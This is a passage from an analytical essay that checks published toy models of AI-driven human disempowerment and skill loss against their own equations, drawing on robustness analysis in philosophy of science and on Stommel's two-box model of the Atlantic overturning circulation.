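Capacity does go to zero if institutions always delegate some minimum share of decisions. Sahoo also claims that delegation becomes complete, but it need not. The function f could level off at 0.6 as capacity disappears and still meet every condition in the paper. The equations contain no costs, benefits or choices, so they can't show that the outcome is rational for anyone. In the text, the point of no return depends on how expensive it is to rebuild capacity, but the equations don't include rebuilding.

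The paper also reports that the point of no return arrives after about 18 years without reform, 25 years with public registers for contesting AI decisions, and 38 years with protected budgets. Neither equation has a term for a register or a budget, so these figures must depend on something the paper does not give. Sahoo is also inconsistent about S. He faults standard proposals for treating public outrage as a shock from outside the system, but later lists as a limitation that his own model treats S that way.

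So Sahoo asserts the equilibrium without deriving it. He checks only whether the result is robust to changes in the parameters, and the three versions above show why that is the less informative test. The equilibrium is still possible. The critical-mass version has a collapse state and a good state at the same a, and a reader can check both with a quadratic equation. Sahoo could probably write a model that behaves as he describes, but he would have to include a way for capacity to recover and justify the form he chose for it.

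### What agreement between false models is worth

Even if every model predicted that AI will reduce people's influence, their agreement would not be evidence that it will, according to an objection that the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober made to Levins in 1993. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) summarizes the objection as saying that we can rely on what a set of models jointly predicts only if we know that one of them is true. If all the models are false, their shared prediction may be false too.

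The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had made a similar point by comparing models with experiments. If several different instruments give the same reading, it would be a strange coincidence for them all to have gone wrong in the same way. But rival models of one process contradict one another, so at most one can be right, and the agreement of the others is not an independent check.

The three versions seem unusable as evidence in any simple way, because all three are false. Nobody believes that influence rebuilds at a speed of exactly P, or exactly P², and having three false versions instead of one doesn't help.

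In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993), Levins replied that he had been writing about how scientists build models, whereas his critics had judged finished ones. He repeated that a conclusion is more reliable when several models support it, and said he had not argued for this in 1966 because it had seemed obvious "to the point of triviality". This is a weak answer. Doboszewski and Elder give a better one, that the objection assumes false models can't make reliable predictions. Engineers use false models all the time, and they need to know whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

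Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, accepts part of the objection but thinks robustness analysis is useful anyway. A modeler looks for what the agreeing models have in common and then claims that, other things being equal, a system with that structure will show the result they agree on. Agreement among the models helps the modeler find this claim, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, in particular from the success of the same kind of mathematics in describing similar systems.

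For the three versions, the conditional would be roughly that if AI erodes influence in proportion to what people hold, and influence in each sphere helps rebuild the other, then faster erosion leaves people with less. That is true, but it nearly restates what a means. A larger a makes x fall faster, or rise more slowly, at every value above 0, so x ends up lower. Mathematics of this kind also has no record of success with influence. Ecologists can compare an equation with counts of animals, but nobody has counted anyone's share of influence over a state, and it isn't clear what the units would be. Weisberg's defense is reasonable for models of predators and prey, but it gives very little support to a model of AI and society.

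Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni, who study the methods of economics, defended robustness analysis differently in 2010. An economic model combines a few claims its author takes seriously with many false assumptions that keep the mathematics manageable. By changing the false assumptions and seeing whether the result survives, economists learn what it depends on. They can then worry less about those assumptions, though they still can't be sure the serious claims are true. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* quotes their caution that this is "not a straightforward confirmation procedure".

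I think this defense fits the three versions best. The serious claims are that AI erodes influence and that the economic and political spheres support each other. In version 1 these claims alone don't produce an irreversible collapse, so anyone who claims one has to assume something more. Version 2 assumes the square and no floor, and the modeler has to defend both as claims about voters, unions and courts. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen point out that finding a result not to be robust is valuable in itself, and here researchers can learn from it which institutions to study.

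Jonah Schupbach, a philosopher of science, argued in 2018 that a new test adds evidence when it can rule out a rival explanation of why earlier tests agreed. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Testing more kinds of pollen could not have ruled this out, but testing powdered minerals did, because minerals are not alive and they jiggled too.

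By this standard, some versions are much more useful than others. Suppose a researcher explains the collapse in version 2 by the way economy and state depend on each other. A rival explanation is that the model leaves out every source of influence that survives defeat. A version with cubes in place of squares would collapse under either explanation, so it couldn't help us choose between them. Version 3 can, because it keeps the dependence and adds such a source, and the permanent collapse goes away. A rival explanation for the result shared by all three versions is that each contains the term −aE, and comparing them can't rule that out.

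### Shared errors

The philosopher Wendy Parker has raised a related worry about climate models. Several research groups may get the same answer because their models share an error, and she concluded in 2011 that agreement alone doesn't justify much more confidence. Climate modelers at least have physics and a long record of temperatures. The three versions all assume two spheres, one rate of erosion for both, perfect symmetry between economy and state, and an AI that only takes influence away, so if one of these assumptions is wrong, it is wrong in all three.

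Doboszewski and Elder use the first picture of a black hole to show what would be needed. In April 2017 eight radio telescopes recorded signals from the center of the galaxy M87, but so sparsely that infinitely many images would have fitted the data. The researchers processed the signals with several different methods and trusted the features that kept appearing. Such agreement is evidence only if the methods would have disagreed had the object looked different. If one method tends to produce a ring whatever the data, its ring doesn't support the others' results. The philosopher Kent Staley calls this spurious convergence.

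The result on which all three versions agree fails this test badly. No fact about society enters the models, so they would show influence falling as a rises whatever society was like. For any collection of models that start from the same story about AI, it is also worth asking whether any of them would have come out differently if the story were false.

Levins also warned about omissions. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is vague but realistic. Naming only zinc and magnesium makes it more specific but misleading, because it then omits nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Similarly, a model of only the economy and the state omits culture, the third sphere in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and so implies without any reason that culture matters less.

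Veit's *Model Pluralism* (2019) goes further, arguing that scientists need several models for almost any aspect of a phenomenon and that philosophers should judge models in sets. That seems right as long as the models in a set really differ, since even ten models can all have the same gap.

### Mechanisms that gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička's critique of August 2026 gives the most detailed account of what such models might be missing, though it addresses scenarios written in words. Besides Kulveit and colleagues, he discusses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. He argues that these writers extrapolate current trends without specifying the social mechanisms, meaning the recurring processes through which people and institutions change how a technology spreads. He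 calls this technological determinism because the scenarios treat technology as driving events and give people little influence over them.

He lists several mechanisms, and most of them would change an equation.

- People respond to what they believe about a technology. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will take over could lead people to stop it. The rate a would then depend on what people expect a to become.
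- People organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects a bloc of people who live off the AI industry to form as well and to defend it.
- Early choices can become hard to undo. Britain settled on a railway gauge by law in 1846, for example, after a long industrial conflict.
- Countries differ. The European Union, the United States and China already regulate AI in different ways, so one worldwide trend may describe none of them.
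- People become attached to AI companions, or they come to resent them.

Version 2 illustrates the point about countries. A country with a = 0.20 keeps about 0.72 of its people's influence, while one with a = 0.30 ends at 0. Averaging the two gives a = 0.25, which is exactly the tipping point and describes neither country.

Organized resistance could overturn even the result on which the three versions agree. Suppose that people push back harder the faster AI erodes their influence, so that the rebuilding speed in version 1 becomes P(1 + 20a²). The 20 is invented, like everything else in the model. The resting point is now 1 − a/(1 + 20a²), which is 0.89 at both a = 0.16 and a = 0.30, and 0.93 at a = 0.60. Beyond a certain point, faster erosion leaves people with slightly more influence because it provokes more resistance. The formula alone is no reason to expect this to happen, but it does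 show that the agreement among the three versions depended on assuming that the public never reacts to how fast it is losing influence.

Jedlička is right that the missing mechanisms could change the outcome, but he is less convincing about the direction, because only some of them work against disempowerment. Lock-in makes losses harder to reverse, and attachment to AI companions or a bloc of people with a stake in the industry would speed up disempowerment. He also admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that present protests against AI are too small to stop its spread. His cases are good evidence that people resist new technology, but much weaker evidence that their resistance succeeds.

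Jedlička also acknowledges that he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios, and he leaves to future research the conditions under which any of them becomes decisive. This is a large gap, given that he criticizes other work for being underspecified. To add resistance to an equation, a modeler would need to know how strong it is, what triggers it and how long it takes to build, and Jedlička gives no numbers for these.

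The timing of a revolt could matter as much as its strength. Jedlička thinks events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. In the critical-mass version at a = 0.30, a revolt that brings a back to 0.16 succeeds if it comes within about 18 units of time. A later revolt of the same strength changes nothing in the long run unless it also restores some of the influence people have lost.

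## Stommel's two-box ocean model: how a simple model gained evidence

Oceanographers have spent about four decades testing an equation almost identical to the critical-mass version of the social model. The equation describes the Atlantic overturning circulation, in which warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. If this circulation stopped, northern Europe would become much colder. In *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow* (1961), Henry Stommel asked whether such a flow could have two stable states under the same conditions.

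### Two boxes of water

Stommel imagined two stirred vessels, one with warm, salty surroundings and the other with cold, fresh ones. A thin tube at the bottom carries water from the denser vessel to the lighter one, and an overflow at the top returns the same amount. Cold water is denser than warm water, and salty water is denser than fresh, so temperature and salt push the flow in opposite directions. The flow mixes water between the vessels, which reduces the differences that drive it.

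In the 1961 model, heat and salt enter the boxes through porous walls. Later modelers usually fix the temperature difference and add fresh water to the cold box at a steady rate to represent rain and melting ice. In Harvard's *The Stommel model*, Eli Tziperman credits this version to Jochem Marotzke's 1990 doctoral thesis. ENS de Lyon's exercise sheet *Conceptual model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* leads students to its equation in a few steps.

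1. Salt moves between the boxes only with the water. The flow therefore reduces the salinity difference at a rate equal to the flow times the difference, while the fresh water increases it at a constant rate.
2. The density of seawater changes in proportion to its temperature and its salinity.
3. The flow is proportional to the density difference, which is the effect of temperature minus the effect of salt.

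Let y be the salt effect divided by the temperature effect. In suitable units the flow is 1 − y, and

dy/dt = F − y|1 − y|

where F is the rescaled supply of fresh water. The bars make the flow count as positive in either direction, since it mixes the boxes both ways. At F = 0.16 the equation has three fixed points.

| y | Flow, 1 − y | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80, strong, driven by temperature | Yes |
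| 0.80 | 0.20, weak | No |
| 1.14 | −0.14, reversed, driven by salt | Yes |

The instability comes from a feedback. A strong flow brings salty water north, which offsets the fresh water arriving there. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes fresher and lighter, and the flow weakens further. The strong flow recovers from a disturbance below y = 0.80 and reverses above it.

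Two stable states exist only when F is between 0 and 0.25. If F rises past 0.25, only the reversed flow is left, and it persists until F falls to zero. Stommel noticed this hysteresis in his own version. He also saw that a temporary disturbance or a slight change in a parameter could make the system jump between states. But he was careful about the real ocean, and wrote only that such a system was full of "possibilities for speculation about climatic change".

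### The same quadratic with different support

The strong flow of 0.80 and the threshold of 0.20 are also the nonzero resting points of version 2 at a = 0.16, because in both models they are the solutions of x(1 − x) = 0.16. When the flow m is positive, Stommel's equation becomes dm/dt = m(1 − m) − F. Influence in version 2 changes at a rate of x[x(1 − x) − a], which is the same expression multiplied by x. Because of that extra x, human influence stays at zero once it gets there, whereas the ocean's flow can pass through zero, reverse, and still be brought back.

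Stommel's model is much better supported than version 2. The product in Stommel's equation comes from accounting for salt, because the amount that moves is the flow times the difference in salinity. Researchers have also measured in the laboratory how temperature and salt change seawater's density. The square in version 2 was chosen only because someone thought a little influence might achieve almost nothing.

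Even the accounting in version 2 is weaker than it looks. People's share and the AI share add up to 1 by definition, but no known law keeps total influence constant. People and AI systems could both lose control of an institution, leaving nobody to steer it.

Stommel's two stable states also depend on salt adjusting more slowly than temperature. In his main example, salt would have twice the effect of temperature on density if both differences between the boxes reached their full size. Two stable flows are then possible only if salt passes through the walls less than half as fast as heat. This assumption has independent support, because cold air quickly cools a warm sea surface but salty water does not bring extra rain. So the two stable states are not built into the model in the way that the collapse in Sahoo's model seems to be.

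The weak point is the third step of the derivation. A flow proportional to the density difference is reasonable for a thin tube, but the Atlantic is a wide basin on a rotating planet. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, explain that a pressure difference between east and west, at depths of about 1 to 2 kilometers, sets the southward flow. The boxes represent only north and south. (AMOC is the abbreviation for the Atlantic overturning.)

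The result also depends on the choice of boxes. In a lecture, Marotzke (2001) worked through a box model that spans both hemispheres and found that more fresh water strengthens the steady flow, whereas in the two-box model it weakens the flow.

### Embedded and autonomous toy models

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish toy models by the kind of support they have. An embedded toy model obeys the laws of a well-confirmed theory. One of their examples contains only the sun and one planet, which follows an elliptical orbit under Newton's laws. Real planets deviate from the ellipse because they also pull on one another, but astronomers can use the same laws to add the other planets and correct the orbit.

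Autonomous toy models, such as Schelling's checkerboard, have no such theory behind them. In another example, people meet in random pairs, pool their money and split it at random, much as colliding gas molecules exchange energy. The resulting distribution of incomes resembles the real one in some respects, but the trading rule doesn't come from any theory of economic life.

Reutlinger and colleagues argue that a model embedded in a theory can provide a how-actually explanation, as long as the theory justifies the model's simplifications and the model's account of the causes is at least approximately true. They think that some autonomous models, including Schelling's, provide only how-possibly explanations. Such explanations are still useful for refuting claims that something is necessary, for teaching, and for suggesting better models. Successors to the income model, for instance, let people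 save part of their money and fitted the data better.

Version 2 is clearly autonomous. Stommel's model is somewhere in between, because its salt budget follows a conservation law but its flow rule does not come from the physics of moving fluids. Reutlinger and colleagues discuss a similar case from particle physics, a model that treats a particle as a hard bag with quarks moving freely inside it. A well-confirmed theory inspired this model, but the model does not obey the theory's equations. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding it gives.

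On its own, Stommel's model probably gives only a how-possibly explanation. But oceanographers know which equations should replace the doubtful rule, so they can check whether the second state remains when they make that change.

### Testing the second state

Other researchers cited Stommel's paper only eight times in its first 25 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A Journey Through the Reception History of a Key Oceanographic Publication*. Interest grew in the mid-1980s, when researchers found that much more realistic ocean models also had several equilibria.

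*Are two modes of thermohaline circulation stable?* reports that a later model, which joined the ocean to an atmosphere, also had at least two stable states. In one, water sinks in the northern North Atlantic, as it does today. In the other, water rises very slowly there and sinks around Antarctica.

In 2005 Rahmstorf and colleagues compared a group of climate models of intermediate complexity. Modelers slowly increased the fresh water entering the North Atlantic and then slowly reduced it. The models showed hysteresis, meaning that the circulation restarted at a lower supply of fresh water than the one at which it had stopped. The gap was 0.15 to 0.5 sverdrups, where a sverdrup is a million cubic meters of water per second. Stommel's theory gives a gap of 0.24 sverdrups for a typical estimate of the heat that the Atlantic carries north, and most of the models were close to that.

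This is an impressive result for such a simple model, but the agreement is limited evidence that Stommel was right. Many of the models averaged the ocean from east to west and assumed a link between density and flow similar to his. Their results could agree with his partly because of this shared assumption, a problem Parker raised about climate models. The three-dimensional models in the group calculated the flow from the equations of fluid motion, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

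Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, then ran the experiment in a full climate model. They gradually increased the fresh water over about 2,200 simulated years, and the circulation collapsed after about 1,750 years. By then they were adding more than half a sverdrup, equivalent to melting the whole Greenland ice sheet in under 200 years. The experiment is good evidence that detailed physics doesn't remove the tipping point, but much weaker evidence about when, or whether, the real Atlantic will reach one.

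Baker and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*. They tested 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse warming or large additions of fresh water, and the circulation weakened but never stopped completely. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and that water has to sink again somewhere. The Atlantic circulation could stop only if enough of it sank in the Pacific instead, and too little did in these models. The two-box model includes neither the winds nor the Pacific.

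The two results conflict less than headlines made it seem. In the 2024 experiment the circulation became much weaker, which Baker and colleagues might not count as a complete collapse. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks describe a similar outcome in standard climate models extended to the year 2300. The deep circulation disappeared in every model under the highest emissions and in at least one model under each of the other scenarios, but a shallow flow remained. That flow would carry no heat as far north as northern Europe, so the effect on Europe would be the same as if the circulation had stopped completely.

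### What oceanographers still dispute

The basic question is still whether the present Atlantic circulation has a second stable state. *Stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2019), a review of the literature, concluded only that nobody could rule it out, and that there were "no credible indications" of how close the circulation was to a threshold. *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, van Westen and colleagues, 2026) weighed the arguments on both sides and concluded that the evidence has broadened and that the present circulation does have more than one stable state.

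Drijfhout co-wrote that review, yet he and Sanchez-Franks write that researchers cannot currently tell whether the weak state in the warming runs is stable or whether the circulation would eventually recover. They add that the question is somewhat academic, since the weak state can last for many centuries.

Oceanographers also disagree about whether the circulation collapses too easily in climate models. For years they mostly worried that the models made it too stable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks raise the opposite possibility, partly because some recent models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases. They list processes to check, such as small eddies that coarse models can't represent, but do not claim that the models are probably too unstable.

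Their account of the trigger also differs from the two-box model. Where surface water mixes down into the deep ocean, changes in heat are at least ten times as important as changes in fresh water. So the simulated collapse starts with warming, while the usual two-box equation holds the temperature difference fixed. Salt matters mainly afterwards, when the weakening flow carries less of it north.

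The number of stable states is also uncertain. *Multistability and Intermediate Tipping of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation* (2023) reports up to nine coexisting stable states in 2.75 million years of simulated ocean circulation. The path to collapse depended on how fast the supply of meltwater changed. The speed of warming matters too, so there may be no fixed temperature at which the circulation fails, according to a Utrecht University release of September 2026 that appeared as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026). In the two-box equation with a fixed temperature difference, a strong flow survives however fast F rises, as long as F does not pass 0.25.

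Measurements have not settled much either. Continuous monitoring began only in 2004, and the trend from 2005 to 2023 is not statistically significant. *Κατάρρευση-σοκ* (2026), a survey in the newspaper Ta Nea, describes a reconstruction in which the circulation has weakened since 1940, and more than twice as fast after 2004. But *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Forecasts also differ. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* covers a study that projects a weakening of 43% to 59% by 2100, and quotes Laura Jackson of the UK's Met Office, who calls it "still an open question" which projections are most likely.

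A clear decline in the overturning would not prove that a second stable state exists, since a circulation with only one stable state can also weaken. Traces of past climates show that the overturning has varied a great deal. It may have helped cause abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, or it may have responded to them.

### Which tests could work for AI and society

Testing a model of AI and society in the same way would be hard, mainly because nobody has equations for society equivalent to those for fluid motion. Researchers could build a more detailed version of the social model, with millions of simulated voters, workers and companies, but they would still have to write the rule for how people regain influence. If every team wrote a similar rule, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as agreement among the ocean models that shared Stommel's assumption about flow.

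Data can partly replace theory. Reutlinger and colleagues describe the sociologist Peter Hedström's simulation of unemployment among people in their early twenties in Stockholm. He gave its 87,924 simulated people ages, family situations and work histories from real records. A model of AI and society could use similar records, but they would describe people whose work employers and governments still need, while the gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens when that work is no longer needed.

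Monitoring is more feasible. Nobody can measure influence the way instruments measure a current, but researchers could track narrower quantities, such as how many decisions an agency makes without human review, or how often officials overrule an AI recommendation. The Atlantic is a discouraging precedent, though, because two decades of measuring its circulation, which has agreed units, have not been enough to establish a trend.

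The hysteresis experiment has the most promising counterpart, on a small scale. An agency could hand one kind of decision to AI systems for a year, take it back, and record how long its staff took to do the work as well as before. Several agencies could do this for different lengths of time, to see whether staff recover more slowly after longer periods, or not at all. The results might not apply to a whole country, because an agency can hire experienced people from elsewhere, which a country could not do if everyone in it had stopped practicing.

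## Two models of lost human skill, checked against their equations

Two papers published in 2026 model what happens to people's skills when AI systems do their work for a long time. One concludes that a society that hands over too much work practically never gets its skills back. The other concludes that growing reliance on AI tips people and AI systems together into a worse state. Anyone can confirm with some algebra that neither conclusion follows from the paper's own equations.

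### Skill and delegation

Three engineers at a South Korean university published the model of lost skill in March 2026. Its variables are H, people's skill as a fraction of full competence, and D, the fraction of tasks that they delegate to AI. The capability of the AI, K, is a parameter on the same scale as H. If everyone is alike, the equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

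The first equation adds learning and subtracts forgetting, at rates set by α and β. The small number ε makes it possible to relearn a skill that has vanished, for instance through schools. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others already delegate (δ). The engineers' usual values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and γ = δ = 0.5, and I use ε = 0.01, as they do to calculate recovery.

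They justify the equation for skill with three axioms.

1. Learning requires existing skill, which gives the factor H (or H + ε). Nobody can learn calculus without algebra.
2. Learning requires practice, which gives the factor 1 − D.
3. Disuse causes forgetting, which gives the term βHD.

The engineers report that skill collapses abruptly once K passes about 0.85. They average benchmark scores to estimate K at 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.94 to 0.96 for later models, which would mean that we have already passed the dangerous region. They also say that irreversibility follows mathematically from the model and is not assumed.

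### Why full dependence is stable

At H = 0 and D = 1, the right sides of both equations are zero, so complete dependence is a fixed point. To see whether it is an attractor, suppose that people have a tiny amount of skill, h, and keep a tiny share of tasks, m. Ignoring products of tiny numbers, we get

dm/dt = −(γK + δ)m

dh/dt = αεm − βh

For every positive value of K, the AI's capability, the share of tasks that people keep shrinks to zero, and their skill follows. Reducing K a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, lowers the rate at which the remaining tasks disappear only from 1.0 to 0.505. Even at K = 0, where the AI can do nothing, the rate is 0.5.

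Part of the reason is social pressure. Suppose people have full skill and delegate 99.5% of their tasks to an AI with a capability of 0.01. The bracket in the second equation is then 0.5 × (0.01 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.995 = 0.0025, which is positive, so they delegate even more. The engineers presumably did not intend this, but it follows from their equations.

The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1, but it also means that people who delegate everything (D = 1) never take anything back, however bad the AI is or however much they regret delegating. They also learn nothing, because they no longer practice.

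The engineers attribute irreversibility to the learning term, which makes learning very slow when skill is near zero. But full dependence is still stable if we drop the first axiom and let teachers and books instruct people who know nothing. While AI is available, the delegation equation and the lack of practice keep people dependent. The first axiom matters mainly for what happens after the AI is removed.

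For that case the supplement does prove that lost skill never returns, if ε = 0. The proof sets H = 0 in the equation and finds that dH/dt is 0, which only restates the axiom that learning requires existing skill. The calculus example doesn't support so strong an axiom, because it shows only that some skills have to come before others. Every child starts with no arithmetic and learns it anyway, usually from someone who already knows some. A whole society might run out of such people, but the axiom simply assumes that books and recordings couldn't replace them.

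### How long recovery takes

With a small positive ε, recovery is possible but, according to the supplement, hopelessly slow. It says that a society with no skill left would need about 2,000 units of time to get back to H = 0.5 after AI is gone. We can check this exactly. With D = 0, the first equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), and integrating it gives

t = ln[(H + ε)/(1 − H)] / [α(1 + ε)]

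evaluated between the starting and final values of H. From 0 to 0.5 this is

t = [ln(0.51/0.50) − ln(0.01/1)] / 0.0505 = (0.020 + 4.605) / 0.0505 ≈ 92

So the supplement's figure is more than 20 times too high. It may come from assuming that recovery continues at its initial speed of 0.0005 per unit of time, in which case H would need 1,000 units to reach 0.5 and 2,000 to reach 1. But in this model learning gets faster as skill grows, and by H = 0.1 it is already ten times as fast as at the start.

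The main text of the same paper gives 77.8 units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25. The formula gives nearly the same values, 77.7 and 27.9, if H starts at 0.01 rather than 0. So the main text, which contradicts the supplement, seems to be right.

With the engineers' usual values, recovery is faster than the loss, although they also write that it is orders of magnitude slower. People who delegate everything take about 146 time units to fall from H = 0.8 to 0.01. If they then delegate nothing, they take about 105 to climb back to 0.8.

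They also claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo. If a unit of time is a month, ten years of complete delegation lowers H from 0.8 to about 0.02, and people need eight years to return to 0.8. If a unit is a year, H falls only to 0.59, and the return takes 20 years. No choice of unit makes the return take longer than about 30 years.

Recovery also depends on α, which nobody has measured. The engineers set α to 1 when they estimated β from studies of skill loss, which found, for example, a 17% drop among students over four sessions with an AI tutor and a 21% drop among endoscopists over twelve weeks. With α = 1, recovery from 0 to 0.5 would take 4.6 time units, or less than five weeks for the endoscopists. This isn't a serious prediction, because the studies measured only how fast people lose skills, and the argument about irreversibility depends on how fast people regain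 them.

### Where the figure of 0.85 comes from

In the equations, a society with full skill that delegates nothing is also stable. A tiny amount of delegation grows at a rate of γ(K − 1), which is negative when K is below 1, so it dies out. This state stops being an attractor only at K = 1, a real bifurcation well above 0.85, where the AI is as good as a fully competent person.

The 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people who follow similar rules with some randomness added. Each begins with H near 0.8 and D near 0.1. The engineers ran the simulation 50 times at each of 50 values of K, and defined the threshold as the value of K at which average final skill falls most steeply as K increases.

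Any falling curve has a steepest part, so this definition produces a "threshold" whether or not the model has one. The engineers varied five parameters and found a threshold every time, mostly between 0.825 and 0.925. This test could only show where the steepest part is, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the threshold's existence is robust.

They held the starting values fixed in these tests but varied them elsewhere. In one figure they vary initial skill along with scope, the share of tasks that AI can do. In another they solve the equations from a more independent start, with H = 0.95 and D = 0.02, and report that skill stays near 1 for all values of K below 1. They should have seen from that result that the 0.85 depends on the starting values.

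This agrees with the equations. At K = 0.85 they have an unstable fixed point at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. It lies on the boundary between starting points that lead to independence and those that lead to dependence. A society that starts with H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, like the simulated one, ends in full dependence. If it starts with the same skill but initially delegates only 2% of its tasks, it ends with nearly full skill.

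When I solved the equations from the simulation's own start, using the engineers' usual values, dependence took over at a K between 0.74 and 0.75. The engineers report a threshold of about 0.85 for both the equations and the simulation. The difference might come from scope, which the simulations set to 0.7 and the supplement's full equations omit. In any case, no single level of AI capability separates safety from collapse in this model, and how much people already delegate matters at least as much.

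### What the school scores test

The engineers also fitted the model to scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of fifteen-year-olds. They used 102 results from 15 countries, with internet adoption as the measure of delegation. With three parameters, the model reached an R² of 0.946, so it accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. It also beat simpler curves, which the engineers say needed 16 to 30 parameters, on a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

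This is a good fit, but it doesn't test whether there are two attractors. The average score across the OECD fell from 500 to 489 between 2003 and 2018. A model with only one attractor, in which skill slips a little as people rely more on technology, could produce the same gentle decline. To see bistability, we would need countries on both sides of a threshold, or a country that gave up the technology and didn't recover its skill. The high R² may also come largely from lasting differences between countries, if the fit takes each country's first score as given.

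The engineers admit most of this. They say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not bistability or a critical threshold, and that readers should treat the threshold as a hypothesis. They also accept that the school data can't establish that the internet caused the decline. This assessment is fair, but in the abstract they present the threshold as something the model has identified and say the school data validate the model.

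They suggest two better tests. The first is whether skill drops suddenly as AI improves, and the second is whether recovery after AI is withdrawn follows a different path from the decline. The second seems more useful, because a steep but fully reversible curve could also produce a sudden drop.

### A threshold in a model that has none

A model published in May 2026 contains a more direct version of this mistake. Its three variables are human cognition, data quality, and the capability of language models. People rely on language models, what people write becomes training data, and the next models learn from it. As reliance, u, increases, the system is supposed to pass from mutual improvement through a fragile equilibrium to decline. This is supposed to happen by way of a transcritical bifurcation, in which two fixed points meet and exchange stability, as they do at K = 1 in the skill model.

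The model can't have such a bifurcation, which requires two fixed points to meet. With the paper's formulas for how reliance controls the coefficients, all three equations are linear in the three variables, so there is exactly one fixed point unless the determinant of the coefficients is zero. The determinant is the product of the system's three eigenvalues, which are the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. For every u above 0, all three have negative real parts, so the determinant is never zero. The model therefore has only one fixed point, and it attracts every starting state.

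What looks like a threshold is the steepest part of a smooth curve. A small linear loop shows how convincing this can look. I made up the following equations, which are not the ones in the paper:

dC/dt = p(1 − C) + q(0.2M − C)

dQ/dt = C − Q

dM/dt = Q − M

Here C is cognition, Q is data quality and M is model capability. Practice pulls cognition toward 1 at a rate p = (1 − u)⁴. Reliance pulls it toward a fifth of what the AI can do, at a rate q = u⁴. Data quality follows cognition, and model capability follows data quality. At the fixed point all three variables are equal, so p(1 − C) = 0.8qC, and

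C = p / (p + 0.8q)

| Reliance u | Cognition at the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 |

The fixed point is stable at every u, although a plot of this could seem to show a tipping point near 0.5. The eigenvalues λ satisfy (λ + p + q)(λ + 1)² = 0.2q. If λ had a real part of zero or more, the left side would be at least p + q in size, which is larger than 0.2q, so every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

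The fall is also completely reversible. If reliance rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and stays there, cognition drops from 0.86 to 0.20, and when reliance returns to 0.4, cognition goes back to 0.86. Raising reliance slowly and then lowering it, as oceanographers did with a parameter in their climate models, would therefore show no hysteresis.

Slow recovery from small disturbances is a weaker clue. The paper on the skill model suggests watching for it as a warning that a threshold is near, but recovery also slows in the linear loop, which has no threshold. There, a small disturbance takes 2.4 units of time to shrink by about two-thirds at u = 0.2, and about 9 units at u = 0.5.

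The three-variable model is presented as conceptual, so it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast, but it still has to have the property it is meant to illustrate. Within the model, heavy reliance on AI does leave people and AI models worse off, but the equations don't support the claim that something breaks at a critical point.

### When deducing a result is a fault

A defender of these models could say that results always follow from premises, so finding the models' results in their assumptions is no criticism. That is true of every proof. The Pythagorean theorem is contained in Euclid's axioms, but people still learn something from it, because the axioms are easier to accept than the theorem and hardly anyone would guess the theorem from reading them.

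A deduction is flawed when its premise already contains the result, because anyone who doubts the conclusion will then doubt the premise too. Schelling's premise was that people care somewhat who their neighbors are, and many who accepted it were surprised by what followed from it. Anyone who doubts that a society could permanently lose the ability to learn a skill will also doubt the engineers' first axiom once they notice what it implies at H = 0.

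Cartwright's *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007) gives a more general account of how this happens. She defends many unrealistic assumptions by comparing them to the plane down which Galileo rolled balls. He made it as smooth as possible, and nobody should criticize him for that, because friction would only have hidden what he wanted to study. But she warns that other unrealistic assumptions can be "totally misleading", and that economists may find them hard to avoid.

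Her main example is also about lost skill. In 1992 the economist Christopher Pissarides asked whether a temporary rise in unemployment could prolong itself. If workers lose skills while out of work, employers gain less by hiring them and create fewer jobs, so more people stay unemployed. In his model, the chance of finding a job in one period depends on the chance in the previous period only if workers lose skills.

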